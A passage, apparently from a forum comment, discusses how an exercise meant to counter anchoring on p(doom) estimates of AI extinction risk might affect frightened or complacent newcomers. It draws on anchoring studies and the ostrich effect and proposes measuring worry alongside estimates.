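This exercise may appeal most to newcomers frightened by a high number and to people who want to reassure them. If frightened newcomers list only reasons for optimism, their estimates will probably fall even if the original estimates were reasonable, as Mussweiler and Strack's second experiment suggests. A fair exercise should also suit someone who first heard 0.4% and might be too relaxed. Low anchors lasted longer than high ones in Yoon and Fong's price experiments, so these newcomers may need the exercise more.

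titotal mentions the ostrich effect, in which people avoid information that might distress them. A frightened newcomer could use the exercise in the same way, by stopping as soon as the number becomes comfortable. It would help to decide on the steps and the number of reasons in advance, and to finish them whatever the result.

A lower estimate might not make anyone feel better. These trials measured participants' estimates but not their distress, and most were about subjects that aren't frightening, such as cars and historical dates. Brewer and colleagues found that an anchor could change doctors' estimates without changing the treatment they chose, so fear may not follow the estimate closely either. Someone who goes from 10% to 2% may still be frightened by a 1 in 50 chance of extinction. Listing reasons why 10% might be too low could even make them more anxious. To find out, researchers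 would have to ask participants how worried they felt before the exercise, just after it and some weeks later, along with their p(doom).
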